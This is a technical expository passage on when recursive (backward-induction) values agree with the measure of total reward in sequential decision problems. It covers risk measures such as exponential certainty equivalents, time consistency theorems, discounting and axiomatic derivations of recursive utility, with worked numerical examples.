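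With this translation, a modeler can look up which measures are possible. The Eilenberg–Moore algebras for lists are exactly the monoids, so every list measure that satisfies the certainty and nesting conditions comes from an associative operation with a neutral element. For lists with two entries, the addition condition is the distributive law. The recipe therefore covers every list measure that meets all three conditions. For probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, Brede and Botta cite a 2011 result by Jacobs that the algebras correspond to convex sets, in which one can form weighted averages.

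### Are the conditions necessary?

Brede and Botta prove that their conditions are sufficient for backward induction to be correct, but leave open whether they are necessary. The definitions settle part of this question, and the answer depends on whether the measured total reward and the recursive value must be equal or only have to lead to the same choice.

With ordinary addition and a reference value of 0, suppose that a measure satisfies the certainty condition and that the measured total reward equals the recursive value in every decision problem. The nesting condition then holds for any nested collection of outcomes with no empty part. For [[1], [2, 3]], we can build a two-step problem whose first step brings no reward and leads to one of two states. One state has a single continuation worth 1, and the other has two, worth 2 and 3. The measured total reward is meas(1, 2, 3) and the recursive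 value is meas(meas(1), meas(2, 3)). These are equal by assumption, so the nesting condition holds for this list. The same construction works for every other nested collection with no empty part.

To see that the addition condition is necessary, suppose the first step gives a reward of *v* for certain and leads to a single state, from which several rewards are possible. The measured total reward is the measure of the later rewards after *v* is added to each. The recursive value is *v* plus the measure of the later rewards, because this sum is certain and the certainty condition leaves it unchanged when it is measured. If the two values agree, the addition condition holds. So for any measure that leaves certain outcomes unchanged, the nesting and addition conditions are necessary for the two values to agree in every problem.

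This no longer follows without the certainty condition. For example, a measure that always returns 0 violates the certainty and addition conditions, yet it makes the two values equal in every problem. This exception is of little use because it also makes every plan equally good.

Backward induction can maximise the measured total reward even when the recursive value differs from it. When the measure is the maximum plus 1, every step of the recursive calculation adds another 1. The recursive value of a plan with *n* steps is then *n* plus its best total reward, but its measured total reward is 1 plus its best total reward. For a three-step plan with a best total of 7, the recursive value is 10 and the measured total reward is 8. Backward induction compares only plans with the same number of steps, so their order is the same under both values, and the algorithm finds the plan with the highest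 measured total reward. This measure violates both the certainty condition and the nesting condition, so neither is necessary for backward induction to choose correctly.

The same argument works for any measure that satisfies all three conditions and is then shifted by a constant. Rescaling such a measure, however, can stop backward induction from maximising the measured total reward. Suppose the measure is twice the maximum outcome and nothing is uncertain. The first plan brings rewards of 3 and then 0, and the second brings 0 and then 2, so their measured total rewards are 6 and 4. The recursive calculation doubles the second reward twice, so it gives the first plan 2 × (3 + 0) = 6 and the second 2 × (0 + 4) = 8. Backward induction therefore selects the second plan, which has the smaller measured total, even though twice the maximum ranks any two lists of outcomes exactly as the maximum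 does.

One can avoid this problem by carrying the outcomes backwards instead of their measured value. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) studies such a procedure for probability distributions. At each step, the procedure keeps the full distribution of the rewards still to come and uses the measure only to choose between controls. Doubling the measure therefore doesn't change which controls are chosen, because the choice depends only on how the measure orders the distributions.

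Marthe and colleagues prove that this procedure can find the best plan in every problem only if the measure has two properties. First, if one prospect is better than another, adding the same reward to both must not reverse their order, or the best control would depend on the rewards already collected. Second, mixing both with the same third prospect must not reverse their order, or the best control in one state would depend on what could have happened in other states. These properties are weaker counterparts of the addition and nesting conditions, because they constrain only how the measure ranks prospects, not the values it assigns to them.

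Backward induction can miss the best plan when mixing can reverse the order of two choices, as it can under the unweighted average of a list. Suppose the first step brings no reward and leads to one of two states. One state is worth 0. In the other, the decision maker can take 3.1 for certain or choose a control with two possible outcomes, each worth 3. Backward induction selects 3.1 because it is better within that state, even if the procedure keeps the full list of outcomes. The whole plan then has totals of 3.1 and 0, which average 1.55. The other choice would have given 3, 3 and 0, which average 2.

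## Which measures of a probability distribution give the same value both ways?

The expected value of a probability distribution satisfies all three of Brede and Botta's conditions. The unweighted average of a list fails the nesting condition because the list does not include the probabilities of its entries. Measures that account for risk can also satisfy all three conditions, but very few do.

### The expected value

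As we have seen, the expected value satisfies the addition condition. It also satisfies the certainty condition, since a reward that is certain to be 5 has an expected value of 5.

The climate plan that selects High and then Low from a Good start illustrates the nesting condition. This example assumes that both outcomes are equally likely wherever the next state is uncertain. The total reward is 5 with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¼, so its expected value is 3.5. In the two-stage calculation, the Good branch is worth 5 and the Bad branch is worth 2 (the average of 3 and 1), and the average of the two branches is also 3.5. The two calculations agree for every nested distribution because they multiply each total by the same probabilities, whether one stage at a time or all at once.

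### Certainty equivalents

The expected value takes no account of risk. A coin toss that pays 0 or 2 has the same expected value as a sure reward of 1, but many people would prefer the sure reward. Economists usually describe this attitude with a utility function *u*, which assigns a utility to each reward. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain reward *X* is the sure reward whose utility equals the expected utility of *X*:

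*u*⁻¹(E[*u*(*X*)])

For example, let *u*(*x*) = √*x*, and let the reward be 0 or 4 with equal probability. The utilities are 0 and 2, so their average is 1, which is the utility of a sure reward of 1. The expected reward is 2, so this decision maker would give up half of it to avoid the risk.

Any continuous, strictly increasing *u* gives a measure that satisfies the certainty and nesting conditions. The certainty condition holds because *u*⁻¹ undoes *u*. The nesting condition holds because measuring an inner prospect replaces it with a sure reward of the same expected utility, which leaves the expected utility of the whole unchanged. Suppose a coin toss pays 9 on heads, and tails leads to a second toss that pays 0 or 4. If *u* is the square root, the second toss is worth 1. The whole prospect offers 9 or 1, with utilities of 3 and 1, so it is worth 2² = 4. If we merge the two tosses first,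 the expected utility is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 2, so the prospect is again worth 4.

The addition condition is harder to meet. Under the square root, a reward of 0 or 4 is worth 1, but adding 5 gives a reward of 5 or 9, which is worth about 6.85 rather than 6. The same risk matters less to this decision maker when the other rewards are larger.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy the addition condition. Fix an extra reward *m*. If a reward has utility *z*, let *T*(*z*) be the utility of the same reward plus *m*. By the addition condition, averaging several utilities and then applying *T* must give the same result as applying *T* to each of them and then averaging. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, so

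*u*(*x* + *m*) = *a*(*m*) *u*(*x*) + *b*(*m*)

Adding *m* and then *n* has the same effect as adding *m* + *n*, so *a*(*m* + *n*) = *a*(*m*) *a*(*n*). Therefore *a*(*m*) = exp(λ*m*) for some constant λ. If λ is 0, adding *m* raises the utility by the same amount whatever *x* is, so *u* is linear. Otherwise *u*(*x*) is exp(λ*x*), apart from a constant factor and an added constant, which do not affect the certainty equivalent.

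*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) traces this result to Gerber's work on insurance premiums and to papers on averages that Mitio Nagumo and Bruno de Finetti published around 1930.

### The exponential certainty equivalent

A linear utility function gives the expected value. An exponential one gives the exponential certainty equivalent, which researchers in finance call the entropic measure:

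(1/λ) log E[exp(λ*X*)]

It satisfies the addition condition because exp(λ(*x* + *m*)) equals exp(λ*m*) times exp(λ*x*). The factor exp(λ*m*) is the same for every outcome, so it comes out of the expected value. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ then turns this factor into an added *m*.

The measure is risk-averse when the parameter λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive. It approaches the expected value as λ approaches 0, the lowest possible reward as λ goes to minus infinity, and the highest as λ goes to plus infinity.

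If the total reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the exponential certainty equivalent is μ + λσ²/2. For example, it is 9 when the mean is 10, the variance is 4 and λ = −0.5. Marthe and colleagues print the formula as μ + λσ², without the division by 2, which would give 8.

Two fair coins, tossed one after the other, show the difference between the exponential and the square root. Each coin pays 0 or 2.

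| Measure | One coin | Two coins, recursive value | Two coins, measured total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential certainty equivalent, λ = −1 | 0.566 | 1.132 | 1.132 |
| Certainty equivalent with *u*(*x*) = √*x* | 0.5 | 1.309 | 1.457 |

With λ = −1, one coin has a value of −log((1 + exp(−2))/2), or about 0.566. The recursive calculation adds this value to both outcomes of the first coin and gives 1.132. The total of the two coins is 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and measuring this distribution once also gives 1.132.

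With the square root, the second coin is worth 0.5. The recursive calculation therefore measures 0.5 and 2.5, which gives 1.309, while measuring the totals once gives 1.457. An agent offered a sure reward of 1.4 instead of the two coins will take it if it maximises the recursive value, but will toss the coins if it maximises the measured total reward.

### Law invariance and time consistency

So far we have started with certainty equivalents and asked which ones give the same value both ways. Kupper and Schachermayer instead start with two general properties of a valuation and ask what form a valuation with those properties must have.

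The first property is law invariance, which means that a valuation's result depends only on the probability distribution of the total reward. A measured total reward has this property whenever the measure itself depends only on that distribution.

The other property is time consistency. Under a time-consistent valuation, if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that can arise at the next step, it is also at least as good now. Recursive values have this property for plans with the same first step, because the measure and addition are monotonic.

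Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show that time consistency is equivalent to a recursive calculation if the valuation satisfies the addition condition and assigns the value 0 to a certain payment of 0. Let *V* be the value that a final payment *X* will have at the next step. *V* is known at that step, so a payment of *V* will then have the same value as *X* in every situation. By time consistency, they also have the same value now, so measuring *V* gives the present value of *X*.

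Acciaio and Penner also describe weaker requirements. One compares uncertain prospects only with fixed amounts. Under it, a prospect must be acceptable today if it will be acceptable in every situation tomorrow. These theorems don't settle the philosophical question of whether an agent has a rational duty to meet the strong requirement.

### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer prove that law invariance and time consistency together leave only the exponential certainty equivalent and two of its limits. They consider bounded final payments, with new, independent randomness at every step, and make the following assumptions about the valuation:

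- It is law invariant and time consistent.
- It is monotonic, satisfies the addition condition and gives a certain 0 the value 0.
- It is relevant, which means that a prospect with some chance of losing a fixed amount and no chance of a gain is worth less than 0.

The valuation must then be an exponential certainty equivalent with the same λ at every step, the expected value, or the worst case. Kupper and Schachermayer write the theorem for risks, the negatives of values, so their risk-aversion parameter is −λ. The worst case is the limit as λ goes to minus infinity. The best case satisfies Brede and Botta's conditions but not relevance, because it depends only on the highest outcome, so a possible loss doesn't lower it as long as there is some chance of avoiding the loss. The conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst fraction of totals, is law invariant but not time consistent.

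Dropping the addition condition allows other utility functions. Another theorem in the same paper instead assumes strict monotonicity, some continuity, and that the value of a sure reward is the reward itself. The law-invariant and time-consistent valuations are then exactly the certainty equivalents *u*⁻¹(E[*u*(*X*)]), for any strictly increasing, continuous *u*. Taking *u* to be the square root therefore gives consistent values for a single final payment. It gave two values for the coins because the first coin's reward arrived before the second toss and the recursive calculation added it separately.

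The original proof approximates an arbitrary reward by a random walk and needs an unlimited number of steps. Beiglböck and colleagues show that two steps are enough. They first consider a gamble at the second step that is independent of the first, and show that its value after the first step cannot depend on that step's outcome. If it did, one could choose two first-step events with equal probabilities, one where the gamble is worth more and one where it is worth less, and compare offering the gamble only if the first event occurs with offering it only if the second does. The two offers have the same distribution of final payments, but time consistency and relevance make their present values different, which contradicts law invariance.

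Independent later gambles therefore have fixed values, and combining them gives the nesting condition. A theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti shows that the valuation is either a certainty equivalent or the worst case. The addition condition then restricts *u* to linear and exponential functions.

Beiglböck and colleagues treat *X* as a loss, so a positive parameter in their formula means aversion to risk. Reversing the sign of both the payment and the result gives a value for rewards, and λ is again the negative of their parameter. They also extend their framework from a single final payment to payments at every step. Under the addition condition, a stream of payments has the same value as its sum paid at the end, so a theorem about final payments also covers total rewards.

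Most of the measures that give the same value both ways depend on the unit of reward. With λ = −1, a fair coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 2 has value 0.566, but doubling the rewards to 0 or 4 raises the value only to 0.675. If doubling every reward must double the value, only the expected value and the worst case remain.

Testing a measure on independent rewards is not enough to show that it always gives the same value both ways. Kupper and Schachermayer point out that their assumptions make the value of a sum of independent rewards equal to the sum of their values, but a weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents with different λ also has this property. Take the average of the expected value and the exponential certainty equivalent with λ = −1. One coin is worth 0.783 and two are worth 1.566 both ways. Now suppose the first toss pays nothing and the second takes place only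 if the first comes up heads. The recursive value is 0.354, but the measured total reward is 0.372.

### When information arrives

A law-invariant measure gives two plans the same value if their total rewards have the same distribution, even if the decision maker learns the outcome of one plan sooner. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a final payment is 0 or 2. The coin is tossed at the first step in one plan and at the second step in the other. The payment has the same distribution in both plans, but after the first step the decision maker knows the payment only in the first plan.

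Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker requirement, adapted law invariance, which requires equal values only for plans that have the same distribution of payments and reveal information in the same way. They show that this allows many more time-consistent valuations. Each step can use any monotonic measure that depends only on the distribution of the next values, satisfies the addition condition, gives a guaranteed 0 the value 0, is relevant and has a mild continuity property. The measure may change from step to step. Conversely, every relevant, time-consistent valuation that satisfies adapted law invariance and the continuity property has this form.

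For instance, suppose the valuation uses the exponential certainty equivalent with λ = −1 for the first step and the expected value for the second. If the toss is at the first step, the possible values are 0 and 2, and the plan is worth 0.566. If the toss is at the second step, the payment is worth 1 after the first step whatever happens, so the plan is worth 1. Both are legitimate recursive values, but no measure of the total reward's distribution can give both, because the distribution is the same in the two plans.

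### Choosing a plan and evaluating one

These theorems concern the value of a given prospect. Marthe and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the best plan. Even when backward induction keeps the full distribution of later rewards, it works in every problem only if the measure passes the two tests described earlier. The order of two prospects must not reverse when the same reward is added to both or when both are mixed with a third prospect.

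Marthe and colleagues show that the only continuous measures that pass both tests are the expected value, the exponential certainty equivalents and measures that rank prospects the same way as one of these. By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous measure that passes the mixing test ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function *u*. If a gamble between 0 and *h* is exactly as good as a sure reward, adding the same amount to both must leave them equally good. Differentiating this equality twice with respect to *h* gives the equation *u*″ = β*u*′ for some constant β, and its solutions are linear or exponential.

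The square root fails the test with the added reward. Suppose the first step brings 5 and the second offers either a sure 1.2 or a toss for 0 or 4. The toss is worth 1, so backward induction selects the 1.2, for a total of 6.2. Choosing the toss instead gives a total of 5 or 9, which is worth 6.85. Keeping the full distribution does not help, because the choice at the second step still does not depend on the 5. Adding the rewards already collected to the state would solve this problem but require much more computation.

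A measure is continuous here if it changes only slightly when a small amount of probability moves or outcomes shift slightly. The worst case is not continuous, since a tiny chance of 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so the theorem does not rule it out. The median is not continuous either, but it fails the mixing test. Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.4 to a state worth 10, and otherwise to a choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has a median of 0, so backward induction selects the sure 1, and the whole plan has a median of 1. Choosing the gamble instead would give the plan a 0.64 probability of 10, and so a median of 10.

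Evaluating a given plan is easier than finding the best one, because one can carry several numbers backwards together. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if one can calculate all of them at each step from the immediate reward and the same statistics one step later. The mean and the mean square form such a set. If the immediate reward is *r* and the later rewards add up to *Z*, then

E[(*r* + *Z*)²] = *r*² + 2*r* E[*Z*] + E[*Z*²]

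Each coin has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2. If the first coin pays 0, the mean square of the total is 2, and if it pays 2, the mean square is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. These average 6. Subtracting the square of the mean total, 4, gives a variance of 2.

More generally, without discounting, the expected values of *X*^ℓ exp(λ*X*), for any fixed λ and for ℓ from 0 up to some limit, are Bellman closed. Marthe and colleagues credit Rowland and colleagues (2019) with showing that no other families of expected utilities are Bellman closed.

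Backward induction cannot always maximise a statistic that can be calculated. Suppose an agent wants the largest mean square and must choose between a sure reward of 3 and a fair coin toss for 0 or 5. The toss has a mean square of 12.5, against 9 for the sure reward, so backward induction chooses the toss. But if the agent has already collected 10, the sure reward is better, because the mean square of the total is 169 with the sure reward and 162.5 with the toss.

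Measures outside these families, such as quantiles, require an approximation of the whole distribution. Marthe and colleagues replace the distribution at each step with a fixed number of equally likely points. They prove an upper limit on the error that grows with the square of the number of steps and is inversely proportional to the number of points. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 points, the actual error was about half this limit.

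### What discounting changes

If later rewards count less, the exponential certainty equivalent loses its simple recursion. Let *Z* be the sum of the later rewards, and let γ be the discount factor. Then

(1/λ) log E[exp(λγ*Z*)] = γ × (1/(γλ)) log E[exp(γλ*Z*)]

The left side is the value of the discounted later rewards. The right side shows that we can calculate it by valuing *Z* with the parameter γλ instead of λ and then discounting the result. The next step requires γ²λ, and so on, so the agent becomes less averse to risk with each step of the plan.

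Suppose the reward from the second of our two coins counts half and λ is −1. The measured total reward is 0.946, but a recursion that uses λ = −1 for both coins gives 0.566 + 0.5 × 0.566 = 0.849. Among the measures that the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem allows, only the expected value and the worst case, which scale with the rewards, give the same value both ways.

For a plan with a fixed number of steps, the remedy is to use the appropriate λ at each step. Problems without a fixed end are harder because an exact calculation requires values for infinitely many parameters, and the best plan may have to change its policy over time. Zhang (2016), in *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility*, notes that with discounting there may be no optimal plan that uses the same policy at every step, even with finitely many states and controls. Zhang proves that such a plan does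 exist without discounting, under certain continuity conditions.

In 1975 Evan Porteus proposed keeping λ fixed at every step, which always leads to a single policy that is best for the recursive value. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) show that, for a risk-averse agent, Porteus's recursive value of a plan that repeats one policy is never higher than the plan's measured total reward, and that the two may select different policies.

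One example shows how much caution the fixed parameter can produce. In the starting state, a safe control brings 0 and changes nothing. A risky control brings 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that brings −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, that state is worth −100. An agent that maximises the expected value chooses the risky control, which is worth 0.917, over the safe one, which is worth 0.826. If the recursion applies λ = −0.1 to later rewards at every step, the risky control is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0, so the agent always chooses the safe one. But if λ starts at −0.1 and shrinks by a tenth at each step, as the measured total reward requires, the best plan is to use the safe control for about 38 steps and the risky one at every step after that.

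In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) tested two learning algorithms based on Porteus's recursion in a simulated walk along a cliff. The shortest route ran beside the edge, where the agent had a 2% chance of slipping at each step. An ordinary algorithm that maximises expected value learned this route, but both new algorithms learned safer routes when risk aversion was strong.

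The difference between the two criteria is small in some problems. If rewards are never negative and every policy eventually ends the process, the best results among plans that repeat one policy differ by at most *K*(1 − γ), where *K* is an upper limit on the expected number of steps. The difference is in E[exp(λ*X*)], which lies between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent. With *K* = 20, the difference is at most 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999.

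## Can a recursive value be derived from axioms about preference?

The comparison of the two values has so far assumed known rewards and a chosen measure, but one can start from preferences instead. Suppose an agent can compare any two uncertain courses of events. If its comparisons obey certain axioms, a theorem may show that they always agree with some formula, whose rewards, discount and measure are derived in the proof. A recursive formula derived this way has a justification besides being easy to compute.

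### From preferences to a formula

The model for such derivations is the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not reverse their order.
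- Continuity: a prospect that lies between two others in the ranking is exactly as good as some mixture of them.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, any other outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with some probability *p* and the worst otherwise, and *p* becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing every outcome of an uncertain prospect with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how good the prospect is. The prospect's value is therefore its overall probability of yielding the best outcome, which equals its expected utility.

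When an outcome is a whole trajectory, the theorem gives each trajectory a number, but that number need not be related to the individual steps. A recursion requires a further axiom about time.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans supplied one in 1960, for plans without uncertainty. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Koopmans with the first axiomatic treatment of discounted utility over time. According to Koopmans's stationarity axiom, if two consumption plans begin in the same way, their order does not depend on that shared beginning. The value of a plan therefore depends only on what happens in the first period and on the value of the rest:

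*U*(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …) = *V*(*c*₁, *U*(*c*₂, *c*₃, …))

The discounted sum has this form, but stationarity alone does not imply a sum. Stationarity also does not determine how to measure risk, because nothing in this setting is uncertain.

### Preferring to know sooner

When outcomes are uncertain, the value of a plan may also depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, give the example of a doctoral student about to leave for a prepaid month in France. The examiners have graded the student's exams, and the student can learn the result before leaving or after returning. The holiday will be the same either way, but some students would want to know before leaving and others would not.

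Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for preferences of this kind. In their formula, consumption *c* now followed by an uncertain future has the value Φ(*c*, E[*U*]), where E[*U*] is the expected utility of the future and Φ increases with it. Suppose a coin toss decides the future. If the coin is tossed now, the agent averages the two values of Φ. If it is tossed later, the agent applies Φ to the average utility. The agent therefore prefers the early toss if Φ is convex in E[*U*], prefers the late toss if Φ is concave, and is indifferent if Φ is linear.

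The same effect occurs with rewards under the square-root certainty equivalent. Two plans each give 5 at the first step and, depending on a fair coin, 0 or 4 at the second.

| When the coin falls | Recursive calculation | Recursive value | Measured total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | measure 5 and 9 | 6.85 | 6.85 |
| Second step | measure 0 and 4, which gives 1, then add 5 | 6 | 6.85 |

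Both plans have the same distribution of total reward, so only the recursive value differs. An agent that maximises the recursive value will give up some reward to have the coin tossed sooner, even though it cannot use the information.

Chew and Epstein prove that this preference is hard to avoid. They assume continuity and time consistency, then add timing indifference, which means that it does not matter whether the coin toss that decides between two futures happens today or tomorrow.

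Suppose future *m* is at least as good as *m′*. By consistency, a toss today between *m* and some other future *p* is at least as good as a toss between *m′* and *p*. By timing indifference, both tosses can wait until tomorrow, when they are simply mixtures. Mixing with *p* has therefore not reversed the order, which is the independence axiom. Over several periods, the value must then have the form

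*A*(*c*) + *B*(*c*) × (expected utility of the rest), with *B*(*c*) positive.

This is the expected value of a total in which each period's consumption can also scale everything that follows. An agent whose preferences are consistent but don't take this form must care about timing in some situations.

### The price of early resolution

Economists had a reason to accept that consequence. In the standard model, people maximise the expected discounted sum of a power of consumption, and a single parameter determines both how much they dislike risk and how much they dislike consumption that varies over time. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two attitudes with a recursive formula:

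*U*ₜ^ρ = (1 − β) *c*ₜ^ρ + β (E[*U*ₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)

Here β is the weight on the future and 1 − α is risk aversion. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily a person shifts consumption between dates. At each step, the formula reduces the uncertain future to a certainty equivalent, using a power utility function. If α equals ρ, the outer power disappears and *U*ₜ^ρ is an expected discounted total. Otherwise the value is not an expected total of rewards. The person prefers uncertainty to be resolved early exactly when risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity.

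Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, quantified this preference by asking what share of consumption, now and in every later period, a person with these preferences would give up to have all risk resolved at the next period, without being able to use the information. They took the parameters from well-known models of asset prices.

| Model of consumption | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Share given up |
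|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent changes in growth, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Persistent changes in growth and volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

With persistent changes in growth and an elasticity of 1.5, the same person would give up 48% to 57% of consumption to remove all the risk. They would give up about half as much just to learn the outcomes sooner. Epstein and colleagues attribute two-thirds to three-quarters of the cost of risk to its late resolution, using a ratio that does not measure that share. If the total cost were 48% and the person would pay nothing for early resolution, the ratio would still be 52%.

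Epstein and colleagues find premiums of this size implausible, though they admit that they are relying on introspection and know of no market or experimental evidence about the size of the preference. Kreps and Porteus had suggested that early information may help with plans that the model leaves out, which could justify a premium. Epstein and colleagues think this is possible in theory but want a more concrete story before they accept a large premium.

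Anxiety is no explanation either, because it can make a person's choices inconsistent over time, which a recursive value rules out. It makes a risk harder to bear the longer one has to wait, so a person might refuse a gamble that will be settled in ten years and accept the same gamble shortly before it is settled.

Epstein sees the timing preference as a drawback of separating the two attitudes. Choosing an elasticity close to 1 divided by the degree of risk aversion would make the premium small, but known models then fit asset prices badly. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) state in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that no existing model of preferences over time can combine consistency, indifference to timing and separate attitudes to time and risk. They identify conditions under which one model combines all three for the problem of choosing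 consumption and investments.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the debate started from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to find exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

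The four axioms of expected utility are enough to derive a recursive value if rewards can depend on the whole past. Let the reward for each transition (one step of a trajectory) be the amount by which it raises the utility of the trajectory so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, so their expected total is its expected utility. But to calculate them, the agent or its designer may have to remember everything that has happened. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition.

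Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider three further axioms, each stronger than the one before. In the table, *h* is a trajectory that follows the transition *t*.

| Axiom added to the four | Utility of *t* followed by *h* | Is the value an expected sum of Markov rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) × *u*(*h*), with *m*(*t*) positive | Only if multipliers weight the rewards |
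| Additivity | *r*(*t*) + *u*(*h*) | Yes |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(initial state) | Yes; each reward is the change in φ |

Memorylessness means that the past does not affect how the agent ranks possible futures. If *t* has just happened, the agent ranks each future *h* by *u*(*t* followed by *h*), and this ranking must match the one given by *u*(*h*). Both functions are expected utilities, and two expected utilities that give the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The factor is the multiplier *m*(*t*) and the constant is the reward *r*(*t*).

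The utility of a whole trajectory is *r*₁ + *m*₁*r*₂ + *m*₁*m*₂*r*₃ and so on. The recursive value is the expected value of this weighted total, so measuring once and measuring at every step still give the same result. But this total can be very different from a plain sum. Suppose a good first step has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, while a poor one has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. A good continuation is worth 10 and a poor one 5. The good step followed by the good continuation is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while the poor step followed by the poor continuation is worth 0 + 1 × 5 = 5.

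The additivity axiom excludes such cases. It concerns comparisons between two mixtures in which one part of each mixture begins with the same past. Replacing that past with another one must not change the order, even if the remaining parts of the mixtures differ. To see why this makes every multiplier 1, compare a coin toss between *h* and nothing with a toss between nothing and *h*. They are equally good. Now put *t* at the start of the first branch of each. The first toss is between *t* followed by *h* and nothing, and the second is between *t* alone and *h*. They must still be equally good, so

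*r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) *u*(*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *u*(*h*)

and *m*(*t*) = 1 unless *u*(*h*) is 0 for every *h* that can follow, in which case the multiplier has no effect.

Path-obliviousness suits goals for which only the result counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where how the athlete performs matters.

The exponential certainty equivalent fits into this scheme. With λ = −1, an agent ranks plans by the expected value of 1 − exp(−*X*), where *X* is the total reward. If a step brings *r* and the later rewards add up to *Z*, then

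1 − exp(−(*r* + *Z*)) = (1 − exp(−*r*)) + exp(−*r*) × (1 − exp(−*Z*))

This is a reward plus a multiplier, exp(−*r*), times the rest. This form of risk aversion is therefore consistent with memorylessness but not with additivity. The square root of the total reward violates memorylessness as well, because rewards already collected can reverse a later choice.

### Discounts that depend on the situation

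Pitis derived a similar formula from preferences over pairs of a state and a plan. Besides the axioms of expected utility, Pitis assumes that actions the agent will never have occasion to take do not matter, that the agent ranks plans the same way before and after choosing an action, and that the influence of future events shrinks to zero as they become more distant. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then *R*(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) times the expected value of what follows.

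The multiplier Γ can vary and even exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Earlier derivations excluded multipliers above 1 by considering an agent that repeats the same step forever. Pitis objects that such a sequence may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot keep making the same opening move.

To show why a fixed discount is too restrictive, Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can step down to a lower one but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0.

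Suppose stepping down from the middle path is worth 80 now and 70 one step later. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the extra step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the middle path forever would be worth −20. If the corresponding values on the high path are 70 and 60, the reward is −3 and staying there forever would be worth −30, which puts the high path below the middle one. Variable multipliers can fit the same four values with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 for staying on the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5 for staying on the high one.

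An agent that only needs the best plan can still use a fixed discount. Pitis proves that for any discount factor in [0, 1), there is a reward function that makes the same plan optimal and gives it the right value. But this reward function may rank the other plans wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one.

Bowling and colleagues derive the multiplier from a single axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For each transition *t*, there must be a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for any prospects *A* and *B*, the following two gambles are equally good:

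- *t* followed by *A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *B*
- *t* followed by *B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *A*

If γ(*t*) = 1, the agent tosses a fair coin between *A* and *B* and does not care which of them has to wait until after *t*. In general, equating the expected utilities of the two gambles and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

*u*(*t* followed by *A*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*B*) = *u*(*t* followed by *B*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*A*)

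and therefore

*u*(*t* followed by *A*) − *u*(*t* followed by *B*) = γ(*t*) (*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*))

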